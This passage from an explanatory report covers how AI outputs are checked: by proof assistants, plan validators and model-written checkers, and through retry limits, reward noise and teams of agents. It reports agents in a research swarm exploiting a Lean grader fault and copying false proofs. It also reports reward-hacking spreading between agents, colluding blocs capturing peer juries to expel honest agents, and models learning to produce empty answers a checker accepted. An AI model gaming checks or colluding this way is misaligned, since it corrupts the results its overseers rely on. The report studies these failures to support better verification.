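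OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since superseded, did best of the ten models, passing 62 cases on average over three runs. Claude 5 Opus passed 59 in a single run and Kimi K3 only 22. Sol had solved every case during the benchmark's construction, when it could see a reference solution and an explanation of each problem's hidden structure. Its failures therefore came from not finding a method or not carrying one out in time.

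In the run that Shu and colleagues analysed, Sol failed 16 of the 40 question-and-answer cases. In eight of those, it had found a suitable method but didn't complete an accepted proof. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra failed 31 and had found a suitable method in seven of them. Both models also sent badly formatted messages or lost track of the exchange.

Finding an answer and proving it to a formal checker are partly separate skills. Practical advice with no mathematical content, such as recording the checker's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14. A general hint about the method didn't raise the total, although more of Terra's failed attempts used a suitable approach. Terra passed 22 when given a strategy for the particular case, so not knowing how to solve the problem was its bigger obstacle.

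Sol and Terra also depended heavily on running code. On 18 of the certificate cases, Sol passed 12 with code and 2 without it, and Terra passed 10 with code and 2 without it.

### Splitting the work into single steps

A long task can also exceed a model's ability because small errors add up, as they did when reasoning models failed on the Towers of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, the system that completed the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning.

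MAKER makes separate model calls for every move. Each call gets the current position, the previous move and the strategy for solving the puzzle, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes that answer to the next step. In the full run, *k* was 3.

Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the calls are independent, the vote picks the right answer with probability

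1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 99.9 percent and no voting, the chance of getting through a million steps is practically zero. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35 percent, and a lead of three to 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need just a few more votes per step. The formula gives the following requirements for a 95 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves:

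| Probability that one call is right | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 40% | None is enough | – |

In the last row, the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, so voting increases its chance of winning. With a lead of three, the right answer would win only 23 percent of the time. Even if calls are right on average, the whole solution will probably fail if the model prefers a wrong move at just one of the million steps.

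Voting works only if the errors are nearly independent. All the votes come from the same model, so voting removes random slips but not a mistake the model makes every time it sees a particular position. In a preliminary test on 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong in two separate runs. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

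The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. When the researchers corrected the format of bad answers instead of discarding them, both votes were wrong on more steps.

The same method could help with checks with many easy steps. In the Facebook example, a checker that was right about 99.99 percent of pairs would still reject nearly every correct list. If it repeated each judgement until one verdict was two votes ahead, it would accept a correct list 99.96 percent of the time, provided its errors were independent. This would take about twice as many judgements.

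MAKER had to be given both the strategy and a way to divide the task into steps. In another version, models propose the divisions and vote on them, but this has so far produced only preliminary results, on multiplying large numbers. Arguments in ordinary language may be harder to divide. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

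## What do external checkers guarantee, and what do they leave open?

The remedy that researchers propose most often is to let a language model suggest answers and have something other than a language model decide which are right. Kambhampati and colleagues developed this into a design called LLM-Modulo, which works as a loop:

1. A language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The model, or a separate program, converts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
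3. A set of checkers tests the plan. "Hard" checkers test correctness, such as whether the timetable works. "Soft" checkers judge matters such as style, and they can be language models.
4. If all the hard checkers accept the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it succeeds or runs out of rounds.

If the hard checkers are sound, every plan the system returns is correct by the criteria they check. A weak solver no longer makes an acceptance less reliable. The false acceptance rate is zero, so precision is 100 percent even for a solver that is right once in a hundred attempts, though such a solver needs more attempts to produce a correct plan.

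The system still depends on the model to find a plan. With a checking program called VAL, the loop solved 82 percent of ordinary block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70 percent of a set of logistics problems. When the names in the block problems were disguised, it solved only about 10 percent, because the model rarely proposed anything plausible. In the other 90 percent of cases the user got no plan, which is better than getting a wrong one. On a travel-planning benchmark with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the loop raised the success rate from 0.7 percent, the best earlier result, to only about 4 percent.

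Planning software that always gives correct plans already exists, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that it may use orders of magnitude less computation than the loop on problems it can solve. They see the loop's advantage in problems that no planner's input language can express. Adding a checker for a new requirement is also easier than rewriting a planner.

### What each kind of verdict means

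The most common external checker for software runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A pass means the program was right on those inputs. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs, so a million tests cover one pair in 18 trillion. Tests still catch many errors, because a typical mistake affects many inputs. But a solver that has seen the tests can pass them with a program that only looks up the expected outputs.

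A plan validator such as VAL works from a formal description of what each available action requires and changes. Starting from the initial situation, it takes each action in turn, checks that it is possible and updates the situation. It then checks whether the plan has reached the goal. This takes one step per action, however long it took to find the plan. If VAL accepts a plan, the plan works in the world as described. If the description leaves out a lorry's weight limit, VAL will accept a plan that overloads the lorry.

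Constraint solvers are programs for satisfiability and similar problems, where a solution is easy to check. If a solver reports that no solution exists, it can supply a certificate in a format called DRAT. The certificate lists extra conditions, ending in a contradiction, and a simple program confirms that adding them could not have made a solvable problem unsolvable.

For the four conditions "*x* or *y*", "*x*, or not *y*", "not *x*, or *y*" and "not *x*, or not *y*", the certificate needs only one extra condition, "*x*". To check it, the program sets *x* to false. The first condition then requires *y* to be true and the second requires it to be false, so *x* must be true. But when *x* is true, the third and fourth conditions contradict each other in the same way, so the list has no solution.

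This makes it possible to check some claims that a solution is the best possible, which Sikka and Sikka considered especially hard. To confirm that a route is the shortest, a solver can translate "some route is shorter" into conditions and certify that nothing satisfies them. But the certificate can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if each whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Their certificate took up about 200 terabytes, which a short program can check but no language model could read.

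A proof assistant can check proofs of nearly any mathematical claim. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof and however convincing it sounds. According to Lean's reference manual, two blue ticks beside a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. The ticks mean little if a library contains a false axiom.

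When someone may be trying to cheat, as in a competition with a large prize, Lean's manual recommends a stricter procedure. The user writes the theorem separately, in a trusted environment. Lean's *Comparator* tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the user's theorem. Comparator can also run the proof through a second kernel, which is useful because kernels can have faults too. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, points out that Lean has had at least one soundness bug.

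### A counterexample too large to write down

One recent success is in linear programming, which means finding the best solution, such as a factory's most profitable mix of products, that satisfies a set of linear constraints. The possible solutions form a polyhedron, usually in many dimensions. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, moves along the polyhedron's edges from corner to corner.

The number of moves it needs depends partly on how far apart two corners can be. On a cube, no two corners are more than three edges apart, which equals the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. Warren Hirsch asked whether the distance can ever exceed that difference, and Francisco Santos found an example in 2010 where it does. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the distance is always at most some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions. In *The Polynomial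 Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls an online collaboration that began in 2010 and tried to prove or disprove the conjecture.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she hadn't looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. She adds that, according to an AI system, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Nobody could write down such an object or measure the distances between its corners, so a proof is the only possible evidence. The disproof rules out a polynomial-time simplex method that visits only exact corners. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real software uses tricks that this model leaves out.

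### Turning tests into proofs

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs have normally taken experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the program.

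The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes about 180 million lines of proofs, which a proof assistant called Rocq checked. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, and prepared fixes. One bug, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

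EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs don't cover other ways of calling the same code, or faults in a real processor that the model leaves out.

A program proved never to crash can still give wrong answers. Even one that ignored its input and returned nothing would satisfy the same theorem. Proving that a program does its job requires a precise description of the job. Claude could go further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, because zlib has a published standard. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the code conforms to that standard.

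### Does the theorem say what someone meant?

A proof assistant shows that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

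People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a faulty definition of "prime number" fitted no number, any claim about all primes would be automatically true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

A person can check the statement of a theorem about whole numbers in a minute, but more advanced theorems rely on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is the proof itself, presumably because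 a list with a group missing or wrongly defined would probably make the theorem false.

The formal statement may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of part of the collection, notes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three papers without Lean code were later retracted over a sign error. But of the 290 results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

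OpenAI's December 2026 papers on four-dimensional spheres show a similar difference. They disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every smooth space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof of one. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains, but the accepted proof doesn't cover that claim.

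Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem still holds, because Lean has checked a complete proof of it. But someone who wants to reuse a step from the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked that step. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong.

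DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. They think hundreds of unread machine proofs pollute mathematics by using up the human attention this process needs. But machine checking does save attention, because a reader who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can skip the proof. The objection is stronger for cases like the 5,600 lines of definitions, where someone still has to read what the machine can't check.

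### What the checker receives

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes similar failures on a much smaller scale. In one experiment, a language model divided mathematics problems into parts, a program checked the results, and the model combined them into an answer. The program passed all 42 of its own tests, yet over three runs the system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems, while the model alone solved all 20 every time.

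Every failure that Yin catalogued arose outside the checker. Sometimes the model set the wrong subproblem, and the checker correctly verified the answer to it. Sometimes the model changed the result after the check, while combining the parts. In other cases, the model wrote the wrong condition for the checker to test.

A checker that confirms each proposed solution by substitution can also accept an incomplete list. One problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, but the model gave only 2. The program substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked, and accepted the answer. With the equation *x*² = 2*x*, for instance, substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, which doesn't show that 0 is also a solution. To catch the omission, a program has to find every solution itself and compare them with the model's.

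Yin designed these tests, which were small and used models from a single family. The model alone solved all the mathematics problems, so they couldn't show whether checking could improve accuracy. But the same kind of failure could happen with any sound checker, because soundness concerns only the question and answer the checker receives.

### Can models write the checkers?

Writing a checker for every new task takes skilled work, so researchers have tried having models do it. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that models could write several of the checkers for their travel planner. *VerifierBench*, by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests this ability on a much larger scale. A model receives a task's instructions and writes a program that must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The benchmark has 222 tasks, such as repairing software or handling a bank customer's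 request, and 4,993 hidden test solutions.

The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A checker that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and a perfect one scores 100. Of 19 models tested with the same supporting software, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1. Its checkers accepted 67.4 percent of valid solutions and rejected 94.6 percent of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 with its own supporting software.

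All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. If GPT-6 Astra's checkers judged a solver that is right 20 percent of the time, about 76 percent of the solutions they accepted would be correct. They would also reject a third of the correct solutions.

The errors are concentrated in certain tasks. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the checkers rejected every solution to their task, and those checkers accounted for over 90% of the false rejections. A user with one solution known to be correct can spot such a checker immediately.

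In one banking task, the model wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless look-up that the instructions allowed. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions in the test because they used the look-up. The model's own tests didn't reveal the mistake, because its sample solution didn't use the look-up. In another case, the model assumed a software repair had to be in certain files and tried its checker only on repairs in those files. Testing the checker more often in the same way wouldn't have helped. Yin and colleagues recommend changing something the task leaves open, such as where the repair is made, and seeing whether the checker still accepts the solution.

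More reasoning barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score. At the higher reasoning setting, it more often used up its 20 trial runs, sometimes before it had written a checker.

People make these mistakes too. The researchers began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and had to drop 45 because the original checkers were faulty. In 35 of those, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A fault in an external checker can cause it to accept a wrong answer.

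### Which tasks can have an external checker?

Specifications leave out much of what people want from software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the implicit rules of how a program should behave. For example, a tool that looks for crashes won't catch an online shop applying the same discount twice. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Until someone writes down the rule about discounts, deciding whether the shop is at fault takes judgement.

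Most ordinary tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't:

| Task | What an external checker can confirm | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Expense report | The totals are right and no receipt appears twice | Whether each expense was reasonable |
| Staff rota | Nobody has two shifts at once, and everyone gets the required rest | Whether the rota is fair |
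| Holiday plan | The trip fits the budget and the connections leave enough time | Whether the travellers will enjoy it |
| Software change | The program passes its tests or has a proved property | Whether the tests or property cover what users need |
| Printed artwork | The size, resolution and colours meet the printer's rules | Whether it looks good |
| Legal letter | The cited cases exist and the quotations match | Whether the argument is sound |

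A program can do the checks in the middle column only if it has the right data. To check a holiday plan, it needs current timetables and prices. Even a sound program will accept a connection that no longer exists if it uses last year's timetable.

A partial check can catch overconfident answers even when no program can decide whether they are right, as in Yin's fictional medical cases. A language model sometimes gave a confident diagnosis without any laboratory results, so a simple rule tested whether each diagnosis had enough information behind it. The rule caught all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct, and raised no false alarms.

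Yin then replaced the rule with the Alvarado score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of appendicitis from eight findings. When some findings were missing, the program calculated the lowest and highest scores still possible. For one patient the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a definite diagnosis. For another it was 7 to 9, so the risk was high whatever the missing result was. The program could work out what the recorded findings implied, but a doctor still had to examine the patient and record the findings correctly.

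## What follows for systems in which AI agents check AI agents?

Developers often have one AI agent check another's work when no program can decide whether an answer is right. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the harm depends on whether the system returns the answer to a user, trains a model on it, or lets other agents build on it.

### Trying again until the checker accepts

A solver that is rarely right can keep trying until a checker accepts one of its answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that retrying improves accuracy only up to a limit, because more attempts make the checker more likely to accept something without making an accepted answer more likely to be right.

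The earlier checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If the solver has a 20 percent chance of success on every problem, then after ten attempts at each problem, the checker has accepted an answer to over 99 percent of them. But 57 percent of those answers are wrong, the same share as after one attempt.

In practice some problems are much easier than others, and then extra attempts make precision worse. Suppose the solver has an 80 percent chance of success on 500 easy problems and a 1 percent chance on 500 hard ones:

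| Attempts per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 365 | 179 | 67% |
| Unlimited | 476 | 524 | 48% |

The checker soon accepts answers to the easy problems, so most later attempts are at the hard ones, where nearly every answer it accepts is wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set, HumanEval+, as the answer key. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set. Weaker models wrote more programs that the checker wrongly accepted. Some of these models would have stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many attempts they made.

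The larger tests have faults too. *Checking the Checkers* cites an inspection of similar programs for MBPP, another benchmark in the experiment. The inspection found that only about half of the programs that failed the extended tests were wrong. The measured gap may therefore be too large, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic.

Stroebl and colleagues also scored each accepted program, adding one point if it was right and subtracting a penalty if it was wrong. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the scoring didn't penalize extra attempts themselves. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. These models are old, and for some models wrong acceptances rose only slowly with more attempts, so the limit of five may not apply elsewhere.

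A sound checker, such as a proof assistant, removes the ceiling, and its false rejections only mean that the solver needs more attempts. A checker that scores answers can also use a higher passing mark. According to theoretical work that *Checking the Checkers* cites, the ceiling then depends on how the checker performs when it accepts almost no wrong answers. If it accepted 1 percent of right answers and 0.01 percent of wrong ones, the solver that is right 20 percent of the time would reach 96 percent precision, at about 480 attempts per accepted answer. But if some wrong answers get the highest scores, a higher mark won't help. Small tests can't show whether it will, because they include too few answers with extreme scores.

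### Learning from the checker's verdicts

Developers also use checkers to train models. The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. A wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same score as a right one, so training reinforces it too.

*Checking the Checkers* compares 58 studies of errors in checking answers. Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers, often because of formatting. One such program rejected 10.4 percent of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Language models more often err by accepting wrong answers.

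If the errors are random, their effect on training depends on how much likelier a right answer is to earn the reward than a wrong one:

*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

The language model mentioned earlier that accepted a third of wrong answers and rejected a sixth of right ones has a *J* of about 0.5, so the theory predicts that training with it would progress about half as fast as with a perfect checker. If *J* is zero, the rewards contain no information about which answers are right, and if it is below zero, training favours wrong answers.

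Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which makes *J* only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent on MATH-500, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. A model trained with this checker reached 0.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent with the unaltered checker. Unaltered checkers can have similar weaknesses. In another experiment, five of ten training runs with a language model as checker collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the checker accepted.

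A low false acceptance rate before training doesn't make a checker safe to train on, because training makes the answers it wrongly accepts more common, even if they are very rare at first. Other errors do little damage because the model can't learn to exploit them. Faulty tests for one set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

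Some developers train models without an answer key by treating a model's most common answer to each problem as correct. This can work well at first. In one case, the most common answer was right on only 37 percent of problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the most common one and so rightly earned nothing. But training makes the model's answers more alike, so more wrong answers match the most common one and are rewarded. In a longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 training steps while the average reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

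A modest amount of outside checking prevents much of this. When the most common answer also had to pass a proof check in Lean, three models did about as well as when researchers trained them with an answer key. They did so even though errors in translating answers into Lean reduced the check's precision to 84.5 percent.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

A team of agents can also fail to check work that its members could check. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, all using Claude models. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

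One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, and the researchers looked at which one the agents gave up.

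Teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, therefore wouldn't have predicted how its team behaved.

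The researchers recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams tested the program and noticed the harm less often, and they were less likely to fix the problems they noticed. Some agents treated fixing them as somebody else's job. The table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing.

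| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with a safety lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. Most of the gain from having one disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped by getting the team to test and repair the program. The specification seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts, but it didn't increase testing. The gain from the group chat could be due to chance.

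Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. A programmer couldn't finish a part until the reviewer approved it. Even instructions to consider the safety of the whole system didn't make review reliable. A second agent's approval may therefore add little if nobody is responsible for testing the finished product.

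The adjustment doesn't prove the cause, because teams that tested more may have differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recorded the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Because the goals conflicted, a lower score in this experiment reflects a different choice as well as poorer checking.

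### When other agents build on a wrong answer

Wrong acceptances add up when agents use one another's results. If a conclusion depends on ten accepted results, each with a 92 percent chance of being right, all ten are right only 43 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

A shared library can also spread the mistake itself. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind paper from September 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues. They asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. The agents had proved 37 when one of them found a fault in the grading software around Lean. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs of the other 34. It added each accepted file to a library that all the agents could read, so others copied the method.

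The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) reports that another 24 percent of the agents objected, and some audited the library and warned the others. They had detected the errors, but this did not change the result. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 472* that they could not dispute or remove a proof, and nobody was reading their complaints during the run.

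Rejecting bad work doesn't always stop it from spreading. In experiments from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an AI reviewer rejected nearly every submission that cheated, yet many agents that saw a rejected submission in the team's record still copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked if it came before the system accepted the cheat, but largely failed afterwards. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying. The paper recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes tests the agents haven't seen.

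### Juries of agents

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a study of agents that could review proofs and punish cheating. It again used 100 agents and 71 Lean conjectures, but with newer Gemini 4 models, in more than 200 simulations. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), 44 to 50 percent of all proofs were fraudulent when the agents lacked these powers. When agents had these powers, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every agent responsible without punishing any honest ones, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other.

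This failed when dishonest agents coordinated and made up around half of the group. They could then take over the juries and use them to expel honest agents. Juries independent of the group and juries of agents designated as "police" resisted takeover better.

The bloc's power depends heavily on its size. In a simple model, nine jurors are drawn at random from 100 agents and decide by majority. A bloc of 30 agents would control roughly one jury in ten, a bloc of 50 would control half, and a bloc of 60 would control about three quarters. Each honest agent the bloc expels also increases its share of the pool for the next draw.

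Even an honest jury can go wrong in the same way if most of its members share a blind spot. The DeepMind agents were also judging something fairly definite, since a file either proves the intended conjecture or it doesn't, so their success is weaker evidence about disputes that no juror can settle.

### Does a flawed check make people safer?

Agreement among models can make people too confident. Someone who sees that three agents have approved a contract may not read it carefully, even if the three tend to miss the same errors. When all nine judges in Kohli's experiment agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Agreement between repeated answers from one model can be even less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the most common answer was wrong on 26 percent of MATH-500 questions and 73 percent of questions from AIME 2024, a harder competition.

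Replacing a human reviewer with an AI checker lets more errors through if the checker misses a larger share of them than the person would have. Suppose a solver gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and a person reading all 1,000 would miss 40 percent of the errors, leaving 80. If the person relies on a checker instead, 60 errors remain at a false acceptance rate of 30 percent, and 140 remain at a rate of 70 percent.

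If the person keeps reading the accepted answers just as carefully, and the person and the checker miss errors independently, the same two checkers leave only 24 and 56 errors, so even the poor checker helps. The argument about false assurance therefore depends mainly on how people respond to a check, and it is strongest when they don't know how often the check fails.

People who know a checker's error rate can decide when to rely on it. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, acting on accepted answers is worthwhile only if precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is above 80 percent. Because the harm from a wrong answer varies, a hospital and a holiday planner could reasonably use the same checker differently. But these decisions depend on measuring precision on the kind of problem they will use the checker for.

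### Measuring a checker before relying on it

The simplest way to test a checker is to give it answers that people already know to be right or wrong, then count the wrong answers it accepts and the right ones it rejects. The people marking the test need a more reliable way to judge the answers than the checker itself. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original HumanEval tests as both checker and answer key, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

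Hard problems with known answers are sometimes easy to make. To test a checker on graph colouring, one can colour the points first and then link only points of different colours. This gives a correct colouring of a network of any size, and recolouring one linked point to match a neighbour gives a wrong one. But such networks may not resemble the ones people need to colour.

Planted errors work in a similar way. *BTAE* (2026) tested a gate that decides whether to allow changes to software, using 14 kinds of planted fault with 40 trials each, and 60 valid cases. The gate rejected none of the valid cases, but it later rejected all 15 valid tasks that used a standard way of loading software only when needed. If a tenth of a team's valid work used that feature, the gate would reject at least that tenth, despite its perfect score on the first 60 cases.

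Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a checker makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 60 trials, that is 5 percent. Showing that a checker accepts fewer than 1 percent of wrong answers requires a test with about 300 wrong answers in which it accepts none.

Because a solver's own errors can be harder to spot than planted ones, a test should also include the solver's real output. For example, experts can examine a random sample of accepted answers to measure precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If 10 out of 200 are wrong, precision is probably between 91 and 97 percent. A sample of rejected answers shows how many correct answers the checker rejects.

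The results need breaking down by difficulty. In work that *Checking the Checkers* cites, checkers rejected 0.6 percent of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent on the hardest. An average can hide a difference like that, as in this made-up example with 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones:

| Problems | Solver's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
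|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 812 of 855 | 2 of 45 | Over 99% |
| Hard | 20% | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 27% |
| All | 88% | 824 of 875 | 34 of 125 | 96% |

A user who knew only the overall figure would trust accepted answers to the hard problems far too much.

Error rates also change when the solver or the checker changes. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring a checker on the output of the model being trained, at the start and end of training, and reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately. For a system already in use, the equivalent is to repeat the test whenever the solver, the checker or the type of problem changes.

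None of these methods directly measures precision on problems whose answers nobody can establish. A user can measure how the error rates change as problems get harder and assume that the trend continues, but that assumption gets weaker as the new problems differ more from the tested ones.
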